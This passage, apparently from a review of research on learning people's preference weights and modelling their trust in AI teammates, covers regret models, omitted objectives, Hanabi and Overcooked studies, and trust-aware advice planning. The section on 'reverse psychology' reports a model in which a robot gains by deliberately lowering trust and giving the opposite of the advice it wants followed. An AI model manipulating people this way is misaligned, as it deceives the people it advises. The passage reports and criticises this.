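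Informative questions can be unrewarding to answer, though. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, simulated 100 users who each ranked sets of four robot movements 30 times. The algorithm treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. When it picked questions for information gain, the average reward of the movements it offered stayed near zero, even as its estimate of the weights improved. A real user could easily conclude that the robot was ignoring them.

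Dennler and colleagues therefore combined information gain with an evolutionary search, which gradually shifts the options towards those the user ranked highly. With 8 features, the learned weights matched the true ones slightly less well over the whole process than with information gain alone (0.83 against 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match), but the movements offered to users were far better. With 32 features, the combined method also learned the weights better (0.52 against 0.37). Real users taught a robot arm to hand them objects and a small social robot to express emotions, and they found the combined method easier and more intuitive than the alternatives.

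Each question can also yield more information if people can say how strongly they prefer one option. In 2021 Nils Wilde and colleagues introduced scale feedback, which replaces the forced choice with a slider that runs from one robot behaviour to the other. Suppose Dana is choosing between one fewer injury and one minute less, and she puts the marker in the middle. The robot can estimate her exchange rate from that single answer, whereas a forced choice would only have shown whether she probably values avoiding an injury at more or less than one minute.

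This slider looks like the one in the Michigan experiments, but its ends are complete behaviours with known amounts of each objective, so Dana doesn't have to guess what she is comparing. Answers away from the middle are harder to interpret because the algorithm needs an assumption about how far people move the marker for a given difference in reward, and some people may avoid the ends of any scale while others use almost nothing but the ends.

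### Asking a teammate about joint behaviour

In most of this research, the person judges a robot's behavior without taking part in it. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the person also takes part. The AI starts without a reward function. It picks two stretches of joint play, asks its human partner which one is better, and uses the answers to learn what the partner wants from the whole team, including the partner's own role.

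The difficulty is that the AI has to fill in the human half of each clip. Bhambri and colleagues tested this with simulated partners in driving and robot-walking tasks. When the AI could no longer see what its partner would do, it substituted random actions, and its performance fell sharply. It also did worse when the partner switched between three strategies than when the partner used only one. In the search mission, Dana might reject a clip because the stand-in for her ignored good advice, and the robot could wrongly learn that the advice was bad.

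The same paper also tested how hard it is to adapt to a helper, in an experiment with 20 people that included no preference questions. Participants cooked and served soup alongside a helper agent. When they followed a fixed plan, everyone finished, in 46 seconds on average. When they could choose their own strategy, the task took 93 seconds, and they reported more frustration and mental effort. Only six took the bowl the helper had passed, and only two of those six finished the task, while all ten who fetched their own bowl finished. People may therefore prefer a joint behaviour because their own part in it is easy. A regression that includes only health and time would wrongly attribute such a preference to the weight on health or time.

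### Judging a decision or its result

All of these methods need an assumption about what people look at when they compare two clips. The usual one is that they add up the reward in each clip and tend to choose the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall regret. In a task without chance it is

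regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

Two clips might each show a delivery van making two moves that cost a dollar apiece, with the van driving towards its destination in one clip and away from it in the other. The clips have equal summed rewards, but the second has more regret because the van ends up with further to go.

If the task involves chance, regret depends on the decision and not on luck, which can make a big difference in the search mission. In one clip, a player walks unprotected into a building with a 60% threat probability and finds nobody there. In another, a player deploys the armoured robot at an identical building, which is also empty. With a weight of 0.9 on health and costs of 10, the lucky clip has a summed reward of 0 and the careful one −1. At k = 1, the usual model predicts that 73% of people with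 this weight will prefer the lucky clip. But walking in had an expected cost of 5.4, against 1 for deploying, so the lucky clip has a regret of 4.4 and the careful one has none. The regret model therefore predicts that only about 1% will prefer the lucky clip.

Suppose Dana picks the careful clip. Under the regret model, this is evidence that her weight on health is above 0.625, the point at which deploying becomes the better decision. A robot that assumes summed reward can't learn this. The lucky clip had no injury and took less time, so no weights make the careful clip score higher, and the robot would have to treat her choice as a mistake.

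Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had learned the rewards of a delivery game before they compared clips from it. Both models predicted the choices only moderately well. The typical probability they gave to the option a person chose was about 57% with regret and 54% with summed reward, compared with 50% for random guessing. The regret model also needed fewer choices to learn rewards that led to near-optimal driving, although both models managed this with enough data. This advantage may matter more with a teammate, who will answer only a limited number of questions. But the delivery game involved no chance, so these results don't show how people judge decisions that turn out well by luck.

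Designers could avoid part of the problem by showing whole missions instead of clips. If two missions start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no randomness, the two models make identical predictions.

A different response is to keep the model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training AI systems on people's judgements). Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret, or teaching them to calculate it themselves, made their choices fit the corresponding model better. Changing the wording of the question helped only in some cases.

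Displaying the number isn't practical, because calculating it requires the weights that the questions are meant to find. Training is practical but tiring. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in the delivery game and then tested them in a new spaceship game, those who had learned to use summed reward still followed it, but those who had learned to use regret did not. The researchers suspect that regret was too much work to calculate.

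A more basic limitation of these results is that the researchers had told participants what everything in the game was worth. The experiments therefore show that people can apply a rule to values they are given, but Dana would have to apply it to her own. If training changed what she cared about as well as how she expressed it, a better fit would be misleading.

### Choices that people find hard

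The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that noise depends only on the difference in score. For example, Dana might compare two missions with two injuries each, one of which takes a minute longer. She might also compare a mission with five fewer injuries to one that is six minutes shorter. If one injury counts as much as one minute, the better option wins by one minute in both cases, so the model predicts that she will choose it equally often. But nobody should get the first comparison wrong, while the second takes some thought.

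In Shubatt and Yang's model (*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, 2024), a comparison gets easier as the difference in value between the options grows relative to their dissimilarity. If dissimilarity is the sum of the advantages on both sides, the ratio of value difference to dissimilarity is 1/1 for Dana's easy comparison and 1/11 for her hard one. In experiments with multi-attribute goods, lotteries and delayed payments, people who saw the same problem twice were up to 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice when the trade-offs were hard.

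In Shubatt and Yang's model, this makes choices between two options noisier without biasing them, so the estimate of Dana's exchange rate could still be correct. The estimate of k is more likely to be wrong, because a robot that learned k from easy pairs would be overconfident about hard ones.

Sometimes the person has no settled exchange rate between objectives to report, which is a deeper problem than noise. Flanigan and Si call this internal pluralism, in which one person holds several priorities, each with its own authority, and may be unable to resolve a conflict between them. Their model keeps the reasons for each option separate instead of subtracting one total from the other. It can therefore identify two states that a forced choice hides: indifference, when there is little reason to choose either option, and conflict, when there are strong reasons for both.

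Such indecision seems to be common, at least when the stakes are high. Flanigan and Si re-examined interviews in which 20 people explained three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort.

They then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose anyway, for example by flipping a coin, following their top priority, or favouring whoever resembles them. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost at most 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst cases. A robot could therefore give sensible advice at most sites even if its estimate of its partner's priorities was wrong, and the error would show only in unusual situations.

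In the simulations, letting people say that they couldn't decide made the estimated weights much more accurate. In one setting, the total error in the weights (at most 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the algorithm assumed. Discarding the undecided answers gave an even larger error, 0.34. Knox and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers, so they may have lost useful evidence. A single button for indecision worked almost as well as separate ones for indifference and conflict. But the simulated people always used the button honestly, and real people might press it to avoid thinking.

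More answers don't help with priorities that concern the whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si describe someone dividing two goods between two people, one of them a relative. This person cares almost entirely about equal shares but has a slight preference for the relative. When a question covers only one good, equality doesn't favour either answer, because both could lead to equal shares depending on who gets the other good. The choices therefore follow the slight preference for the relative. An algorithm that fits them perfectly will recommend giving the relative both goods, which is close to the worst possible result for someone who wants equal shares.

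Dana's wish to finish with at least 50 points of health is a priority of this kind. Whether she should take a risk at the twelfth site depends on how much health she loses at the other 39, so her choices about a single site can't fully express this wish. Choices between whole missions could express it if some missions end with fewer than 50 points and the regression has a term for whether a mission ends below 50.

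## Which objectives do people weigh when they work with an AI?

Sliders and pairwise choices both start from a researcher's list of objectives. If a player also cares about something not on the list, such as sparing the armoured robot, an analyst who doesn't know about it will attribute its influence to the listed objectives or treat it as noise. This omitted-objective problem also occurs when people rate AI responses and react to features that no survey covered.

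### A wish for predictability that looks like caution

Suppose Dana can pick one of two recommender robots for her next mission. The first advises deploying the armoured robot almost everywhere, so she knows what to expect. The second judges each site separately, and she can't predict its advice. Using the first leads to one fewer injury but takes longer. As before, Dana gives a weight of 2 to avoiding an injury and 2 to saving a minute. She also gives a weight of 3 to having a predictable recommender, which is equal to saving a minute and a half.

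If the cautious robot takes 30 seconds longer, its advantage is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, so the noisy-choice rule has Dana picking it 98% of the time. If it takes two minutes longer, its advantage is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, and she picks it 73% of the time. An analyst who has listed only health and time gets two equations:

a − 0.5b = 4

a − 2b = 1

The solution is a = 5 and b = 2. The weight on time is right, but the 3 points that belong to predictability have been added to health. These weights suggest that Dana would accept two and a half minutes of delay per injury avoided, when she would actually accept one. A robot using them would advise her to deploy wherever the threat probability is above 10%, although her own threshold is 25%. The equations fit her choices exactly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error, and more choices of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

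The analyst attributes the effect of predictability to health because the safer robot is also the predictable one in every pair. If the riskier robot were the predictable one in half the pairs, Dana would pick the safer robot 55% of the time when it took 30 seconds longer and 37% of the time when it took two minutes longer. The analyst would then estimate her exchange rate almost correctly but get weights about a quarter of their true size, so Dana would seem to have sensible priorities but choose carelessly.

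| | Injury avoided (a) | Minute saved (b) | Delay accepted per injury | Weight on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's true weights | 2 | 2 | 60 seconds | 0.80 |
| Safer robot always the predictable one | 5 | 2 | 150 seconds | 0.91 |
| Safer robot predictable in half the pairs | 0.45 | 0.49 | 55 seconds | 0.78 |

In this example, Dana can see how predictable the robots are, and only the analyst leaves predictability out. Researchers can also leave an objective out of the options they show people. Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007), in *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments*, varied which product attributes people saw, which changed the estimated weights and how variable the choices were. Showing more of the relevant attributes made choices more variable but reduced the bias. People may also guess a missing attribute from the ones they see. In earlier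 research cited by Islam and colleagues, consumers guessed a product's quality from its price, or its price from its quality. A player who knows only that a robot is slow might similarly assume that it is careful.

### Sharing targets with an AI

Some other possible objectives come from experiments in which people compared AI partners. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, analysed the choices of 287 online participants in a game where a player and an AI each steer an avatar around a circular arena to intercept moving targets. The stated goal was the highest possible team score. Each participant played three-minute rounds with two of five AIs, once with at most 5 targets in the arena and once with at most 15, and each time picked the AI they preferred.

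One AI, called Ignorant, planned its own best route and often took targets the player was already chasing. Another, Omit, left those targets alone. The other three were variants of Omit. Divide kept to the half of the arena away from the player, Delay waited about as long between targets as the player did, and Bottom-Feeder went for the least valuable targets.

Ignorant produced the best team score with few targets, narrowly ahead of Omit, but there was no clear difference between the two with many. Participants still preferred Omit. With few targets, they chose Omit in 65% of its comparisons and Ignorant in only 20%. With many targets, the figures were 62% and 23%.

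To explain the choices, Mayer and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression that gives exchange rates between injuries and minutes, but with features of the AI partners. Participants preferred AIs whose scores were closer to their own. The Bayes factor for this score gap was 7 when there were few targets and 272 when there were many. A Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the data are if a feature matters than if it doesn't. When targets were scarce, the evidence was even stronger that people disliked an AI that took targets from them.

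Neither the player's score nor the AI's score predicted choice, but this evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that performance did not drive preferences. The Bayes factors for the scores were between 0.8 and 1.4, and the researchers' own threshold for evidence that a feature doesn't matter is a value below 1/3. The gap is also calculated from the two scores, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Participants also received the same $5 regardless of their score.

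Equality can't be the whole explanation either. The researchers designed Delay to narrow the gap, but it won only about half of its comparisons. Bottom-Feeder won 67% of its comparisons when there were few targets but 44% when there were many. With many targets, it passed up valuable ones that the player couldn't reach alone, and participants apparently minded the waste.

The gameplay measures predicted 62% of choices correctly, while participants' ratings of the AIs predicted 84% with few targets and 81% with many. The gameplay measures may be missing something. The ratings may also have predicted better because participants rated both AIs side by side just before choosing, and anyone who liked one of them would probably rate it higher on almost everything.

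### Good scores and good teamwork in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players stack cards in order without seeing their own hands, and can communicate only through a few permitted hints. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested whether measurements of an AI's play could predict how people would rate it. They had AIs play together and measured their scores and habits. Then 241 people played four games with each of two AIs from a pool of eight, including one that made random moves. The rating they tried to predict was a teamwork score out of 35, which summed people's answers to six questions on topics such as trust and understanding.

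The researchers describe the correlations with this rating as weak to moderate, from 0.2 to 0.5. These correlations depend heavily on the random player, and several fall below 0.2 when it is excluded.

| Measure of the AI's play | Correlation with the teamwork rating | Without the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Score in games with the human | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score when playing with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
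| Score when playing with unrelated AIs | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of its actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How often it discards a card it knows to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The team's actual score accounts for at most 12% of the variation in ratings. People may still care a fair amount about winning, because on the fitted line a perfect score of 25 goes with a rating about 9 points higher than a score of 0, or 5 points higher if the random player is left out. The measures from AI-only games are averages for each AI, so they can't explain why two people who played with the same AI rated it differently. With only eight AIs, it is also hard to tell which of an AI's many habits people were reacting to.

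The study also cannot show whether people value predictability. One of the six questions behind the teamwork rating was whether the AI was predictable, so an AI that people found predictable automatically got a higher rating.

Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, and this may have been more informative. Of the presses made after the AI played a card, 43% followed a play that was predictably going to fail, given the information the AI had. Such blunders usually lose points, so people may dislike them because they want to win. But Siu and colleagues suspect that a good long-term move could also damage trust if it looks like a blunder at the time.

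### Partners whose behaviour people can set

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let people set some of an AI's weights in Overcooked, a game in which two chefs put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. During training, the AI received a weight for each of several jobs as input, and got that much extra reward whenever it did the job. The weights changed at random from one episode to the next, so the AI learned to behave differently under different weights. Players could later set "Delivering Dishes" and "Onions in Pot" to encourage, neutral or discourage.

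Each of the 116 participants played in two of the study's five kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with each of three versions of this AI. One version let them choose its settings, one showed settings they could not change, and one hid its settings. They then picked a version for a final round, and in all five kitchens they were most likely to pick the one they could control.

After each round, participants also rated the controllable AI as more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings, by 1.39 steps on a 21-step scale after adjusting for the score, the kitchen and the settings. Each delivered dish added 1.23 steps, so control raised enjoyment about as much as 1.1 extra dishes. This doesn't show how many dishes people would give up for control.

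The evidence on predictability is mixed. McDonald and Gonzalez reasoned that people who want a predictable partner will encourage the AI to do one job and discourage it from doing the other. In three of the five kitchens, participants favoured such settings even though other settings scored as well or better. But with nine possible combinations and three rounds of practice, they could hardly have known which scored best. They may also have chosen these settings because they wanted to do the other job themselves. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports an Overcooked study in which people working with an AI tended to deliver the dishes themselves, with no visible effect on team performance.

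In the ratings, however, participants found the AI with visible but fixed settings 1.76 steps more predictable than the one with hidden settings, though not clearly more effective or enjoyable. Knowing what the AI would do apparently added little unless people could also change its behavior.

### Why a favourite partner doesn't reveal a weight

None of these studies measures an objective weight of the kind a search-mission robot needs. A player may prefer the AI that leaves her the valuable targets but still play entirely for the team score, in which case her choice of partner would poorly predict which target she will chase. The settings in Overcooked are even further from a weight on outcomes, because someone who discourages the AI from delivering soup presumably still wants the soup delivered.

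The results also depend on how much the partners' scores differed. People can't use score to choose between two partners whose teams score about the same, as Ignorant's and Omit's did. When the differences are large, people often prefer the higher-scoring partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three AIs. The best averaged 476 points, against 370 and 356 for the others, and 48 people ranked it first. McDonald and Gonzalez found something similar in an earlier experiment with 59 people, who preferred the higher-scoring of two AIs in four out of five kitchens. Score may not have been the reason in either case, since an AI that scores well may also be easier to work with.

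People can prefer an AI that leads to a worse outcome because they misjudge which option works better. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated on their behalf, although the negotiating AI led to the highest welfare. Some mentioned trust and control. But many who chose the adviser said it was more effective, so they may have wanted the best outcome and been wrong about which AI would produce it.

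Each game also limits which objectives can matter. Nobody gets hurt in the target game, and Hanabi players can't ask their partner to explain a move. Siu and colleagues point out that varied actions might be welcome in Hanabi but unwelcome in a factory. In the search mission, the player already has the final say, though predictable advice could still matter to her, as could the feeling that her own judgement contributes. The three studies are a good source of objectives for the list, but not of the weights people give them.

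### Building the list before measuring weights

People leave out many of their objectives when asked to list them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) gave business students a week to think about what mattered to them in choosing a summer internship. The 28 who finished the study later ticked an average of 14.8 objectives on a master list, but had come up with only 6.8 of these themselves. They rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as their own, at 6.8 out of 9 compared with 7.4. In another of the paper's experiments, 35% of 70 executive students did not list the objective they later ranked first in choosing a business school.

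Ticking a box is easy, so the master list probably made some objectives look more relevant than they were. But participants didn't rate every objective as important. A made-up objective that the researchers added to the internship ratings scored only 2.9.

Designers of a search mission could therefore let people play a few pilot missions, ask an open question about what they were trying to achieve and what made the robot good or bad, and only then show them a combined list. In later experiments, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, got people to list more objectives by giving them category names, or by challenging them to do better and warning that important ones were missing. Designers can also add objectives from recent questionnaires. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) has players rate the balance of work as well as fluency, trust and satisfaction,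 and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers scales for how cooperative an AI partner seems. An open question alone can miss objectives that matter to people. In the target game, participants' explanations often mentioned teamwork but rarely fun or ease of play, although ratings of both predicted their choices when there were many targets.

The combined list will need pruning. The internship list included both a better résumé and better chances of a full-time job, and weighting these separately could count the same benefit twice. Dana may value predictability for its own sake, or only because it lets her plan faster, in which case the minutes saved already cover it. Collins and colleagues treated enjoyment as an objective in assigning work, and it too may matter for its own sake or only because it serves another objective on the list.

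Pilot choices can then show which candidate objectives matter. The simplest test offers two options that are equal on every listed objective. If two robots lead to the same injuries and take the same time, a model with only health and time predicts that Dana will pick each one half the time, but she will pick the predictable robot 95% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the candidate objectives should vary independently, so that the predictable robot isn't always the safer one.

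Even a careful list of objectives may miss one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for a robot to detect this. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list doesn't include distance from the table. The robot estimates the weights and the rationality coefficient together. If no set of weights makes the push likely, only a low coefficient fits, so the robot learns little from the push. In an earlier version of this work, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), limiting learning in this way significantly reduced unintended learning.

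This test would detect Dana's wish for predictability if the safer robot were the predictable one in only half the pairs, because the estimated weights would shrink. It would miss the wish if the safer robot were always the predictable one, because a high weight on health would then explain her choices perfectly. Bobu and colleagues likewise warn that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise when the objectives it already considers explain the person's behaviour fairly well.

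A low coefficient could also mean that the player is careless. Repeating some pairs helps distinguish carelessness from an unlisted objective, since a careless player will contradict herself and a player with an unlisted objective mostly won't. In the half-and-half case with 30 extra seconds, the fitted model predicts that Dana will give the same answer to a repeated pair 51% of the time, but she would actually do so about 88% of the time. The repeats have to be far enough apart that she doesn't remember her earlier answer.

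## How do weights predict what a person on the team will do?

The noisy-choice rule predicts what a player with known weights would do alone. But players in the search mission also get advice from the robot, and some will follow it even when their own weights favour the other option. The Michigan researchers therefore also track a number for the player's trust in the robot, which the player's weights affect too.

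### Following the advice or deciding alone

In the model that Bhat and colleagues built, trust t lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability that the player simply does what the robot recommends. Otherwise the player decides by the noisy-choice rule, using their own weights, and may still end up choosing the recommended action. If q is the probability that they would choose it on their own, then

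P(player takes the advice) = t + (1 − t) × q

Suppose Dana and another player, Leo, reach a site with a threat probability of 60%. Dana's weight on health is 0.8 and Leo's is 0.3, and both have a trust of 0.67. With costs of 10 and k = 1, the model predicts how often each will deploy the armoured robot.

| | Deciding alone | Advised to deploy | Advised to walk in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (0.8) | 94% | 98% | 31% |
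| Leo (0.3) | under 1% | 67% | under 1% |

Changing the advice changes either player's chance of deploying by 67 percentage points, which equals their trust of 0.67. For the same advice, the two players' chances differ by 31 points because their weights differ. If both had a trust of 0.9, that gap would shrink to 9 points, so weights are most useful for predicting people who don't trust the robot much.

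The prediction for Leo looks too strong. He can see the threat probability on his screen and would rather take the injury than the delay, yet the model predicts that he will deploy two times out of three because the robot recommends it. He might trust the robot to read the scan correctly and still disagree with its priorities, but the model uses only one number for both. The general direction of the prediction has better support. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fits a trust-based model to people's behaviour with a delivery robot and finds that they were more likely to let the robot work autonomously when their trust was high.

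### Advice judged by its result

The rule for updating trust comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They describe trust with a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters. One parameter, α, grows with each good experience of the robot, and the other, β, grows with each bad one. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

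trust = α/(α + β)

Guo and Yang counted the robot's performance as a success or a failure in the same way for everyone. That doesn't work when people disagree about what a good result is. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, therefore counted advice as a success if following it would have earned more reward than doing the opposite, given what turned out to be at the site. In the later model, the player's own weights determine those rewards. The table shows whether the same advice succeeds for different players when the penalties for an injury and a deployment are both 10.

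| Advice | At the site | Weight between 0.5 and 1 | Weight below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Threat | Success | Failure |
| Deploy | Nobody | Failure | Failure |
| Walk in | Threat | Failure | Success |
| Walk in | Nobody | Success | Success |

Suppose α is 100 and β is 50, which gives the trust of 0.67 that Dana and Leo started with. Guo and Yang illustrate their model by adding 20 to α after a success and 50 to β after a failure. The robot advises both players to walk in, and there is a threat inside. Under Dana's weights, walking in gave a loss of 8 and deploying would have given a loss of 2, so the advice counts as a failure. This raises β to 100 and lowers her trust to 0.50. Under Leo's weights, walking in gave a loss of 3 and deploying would have given a loss of 7, so the advice counts as a success. This raises α to 120 and his trust to 0.71.

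Trust also changes less with each new outcome as experience accumulates. If Dana had started with an α of 1,000 and a β of 500, the same failure would have lowered her trust by only 2 points out of 100.

The model has predicted people's reported trust reasonably well. Guo and Yang tested it on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones, and the typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 2022 experiment, where 45 people each searched 100 houses, the typical error was 0.13. The researchers fitted the parameters to each person and found three groups. Some people's trust followed the model closely and was generally high, others' was just as predictable but low, and a third group's changed too quickly for the model to track.

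However, the 2022 experiment did not estimate each person's weights. Bhat and colleagues suggested doing so as future work. The result therefore supports judging advice by reward, but doesn't show that personal weights improve predictions of trust.

### Saving trust for a later site

Since advice changes trust and trust changes what players do later, the robot has to plan ahead. It begins with the last site, where future trust is worthless and the best advice is whatever gives the highest expected reward. Then it works backwards through the mission and scores each possible piece of advice:

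value = expected reward at this site + γ × expected value of the resulting trust

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This method is called value iteration.

Suppose a robot with a weight of 0.9 on health is advising Leo, and two sites remain, with threat probabilities of 20% and 90%. At the first site, the penalty under the robot's weights is 1 for deploying and 1.8 on average for walking in. Advice to deploy makes Leo 67 percentage points more likely to do it, so the advice lowers the average penalty by 0.67 × 0.8, or about 0.53.

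But Leo counts any advice to deploy as a failure, so his trust would fall to 0.50. Advice to walk in would raise it to 0.71. At the second site he would almost never deploy on his own, and by the robot's weights each deployment there saves 7.1. The extra 0.21 of trust is therefore worth about 1.4, or 1.3 with a γ of 0.9. The robot should give Leo the advice he prefers at the safer first site, which is to walk in, even though deploying scores better there. He would then be more likely to follow its advice to deploy at the dangerous second site.

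This plan depends on knowing Leo's weight. A robot that assumed he shared its weight of 0.9 would predict that he would deploy at the second site anyway. It would place almost no value on his trust and recommend deploying at both sites.

### Equal weights and low trust

Bhat and colleagues simulated missions to find out how trust at the end depends on the two sets of weights. They took the simulated players' trust parameters from the 2022 experiment's data. Each site had a 30% chance of a threat in one set of missions and a 70% chance in another. The drone's scan was informative but imperfect, with readings most often around 0.1 for empty sites and 0.9 for sites with a threat.

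Trust could become very low when a cautious player worked with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse. This loss of trust was much clearer at the higher threat rate. When the researchers held the weights fixed and varied the threat rate, trust stayed high in mismatched pairs as long as threats were rare.

Most of this follows from the success table. A robot with a weight of 0.4 scores best by always advising players to walk in, and Dana counts that advice as a success only when nobody is there. Nobody is there at 70% of sites in the first set of missions, but only 30% in the second. The next table applies Guo and Yang's gains to 40 sites, starting from a trust of 0.67 and ignoring planning for future trust. Its values illustrate the mechanism and are not Bhat and colleagues' results.

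| Player | Robot | Final trust, 30% threats | Final trust, 70% threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (0.8) | Always advises walking in (0.4) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Leo (0.3) | Always advises walking in (0.4) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Extremely cautious (0.99) | Nearly always advises deploying (0.99) | 0.19 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the player and the robot have identical weights, but trust is still low. Bhat and colleagues found the same in their simulation when the player and robot were both extremely averse to risk. The robot maximises expected reward, so it recommends deploying even when a threat is unlikely. The simulated player judges the advice by whether there was a threat, and usually there wasn't one.

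Dana would have a milder version of the same problem. At a site with a 30% threat, deploying is the right choice by her weights, but there is a 70% chance that the advice will look like a waste of time. For anyone whose weight on health is between 0.5 and 1, the advice most likely to count as a success is to deploy only when the threat probability is above 50%. A robot with a health weight of 0.67 would follow that rule, whatever the player's weight.

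Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between fully matching a person's weights and ignoring them. But in this model, a robot that moved from Dana's weight of 0.8 to 0.67 would gain trust by giving her worse advice. It might be better to help people judge advice by the odds rather than by how it turned out. In the Michigan missions, the screen that asks for a trust rating already shows the drone's threat estimate next to what was actually at the site.

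The simulation also compared a robot that learned the player's weight with one whose weight stayed at 0.5. Their results were about the same for players with a weight below 0.5, because both gave advice that suited those players. For players with a weight above 0.5, the fixed robot lost the players' trust as threats became more common, while the learning robot kept it.

### If a distrusting person does the opposite

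The Michigan group had earlier considered a different assumption about people who don't trust the robot. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, compared people who ignore advice they distrust with people who do the exact opposite of it. In the second case

P(player takes the advice) = t

and the player's own weights have no direct effect. If Dana and Leo both had a trust of 0.33 and the robot told them to walk into a site with a 60% threat, this rule would have each of them deploying 67% of the time. The rule with personal weights gives 63% for Dana and under 1% for Leo.

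A robot that assumes the opposite rule can have an incentive to make the person distrust it. At a trust of 0.2, the rule predicts that advising against protective gear will get the person to put it on 80% of the time. A highly distrusted robot is therefore as useful as a trusted one, and only a trust near 0.5 leaves it without influence. Failures also change trust more than successes do, so a robot that starts near 0.5 does best by lowering trust on purpose. In a simulation of 15 sites, repeated 10,000 times, an accurate robot that assumed this rule scored better when the person's initial trust was 0.33 (−768) than when it was 0.67 (−798).

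Guo and colleagues then added a bonus for gaining trust, and this bonus shrinks as the mission goes on. The table shows the average team score, with final trust in brackets, when the robot is accurate and trust starts at 0.33.

| Robot's assumption about distrust | What the person really does | Task reward only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
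| Does the opposite | Decides alone | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
| Decides alone | Decides alone | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |
| Decides alone | Does the opposite | −878 (0.48) | −877 (0.48) |

The bonus lowers the score by 65 points if the person does the opposite, but recovers about half of the loss if the robot wrongly expects this. Psychologists have reported reverse psychology between people, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether anyone treats a robot this way. Bhat and colleagues still used the opposite rule to plan the robot's advice in their 2022 experiment, and afterwards called for other models. The later rule, in which a distrusting player falls back on their own weights, seems a much safer default, because someone who ignores a robot usually still has preferences about outcomes such as being shot.

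The size of the bonus in 2021 was a guess. In their 2023 work on reward shaping, Guo and colleagues found a way to limit what it can cost. Designers choose a function φ of the player's trust, and the robot's bonus at each site is

bonus = γ × φ(trust after the site) − φ(trust before it)

Over a whole mission, the discounted bonuses cancel out except for the first and last values of φ. The robot therefore loses at most the discounted difference between the highest and lowest values of φ across possible final levels of trust. Designers who will accept a loss of 10 points can pick a φ that varies by at most 10.

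Robots that share a space with people face a related trade-off between influence and trust. A robot that is hard to predict can keep influencing people over many encounters, but people trust it less if it behaves erratically. The controller in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) balances the two. In a user study, participants trusted it more than they trusted controllers designed only for influence, and it avoided the loss of task performance that came with designing only for trust.

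### Cooking partners with made-up weights

Weights can also help an AI prepare for people it has never met. Researchers usually trained an AI for Overcooked with a pool of artificial partners that all tried to get the highest score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, pointed out that real players may care about other things. In one of their kitchens, onion soup is the most efficient dish, so every partner in the pool learned to make it. When a human started a tomato soup, the AI added onions to the pot and made the soup worthless.

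Hidden-Utility Self-Play gives artificial partners a reward that is a weighted sum of game events, such as putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish or delivering a soup. It draws the weights at random and trains one partner for each set. Many different sets produce the same behaviour, much as every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 does in the search mission. The method therefore keeps only the partners whose events differ most. Without this step, the final AI did worse in two of three kitchens. Half of the final pool of 36 partners had made-up preferences and the other half played for the score.

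The resulting AI scored 278 with a scripted partner that put only tomatoes in the pot, while AIs from three earlier methods scored between 16 and 23. The tomato script was an ideal case for the new method, and the gains were much smaller elsewhere and marginal with models that imitated human players. In a test with 60 people, however, only this AI ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already held some.

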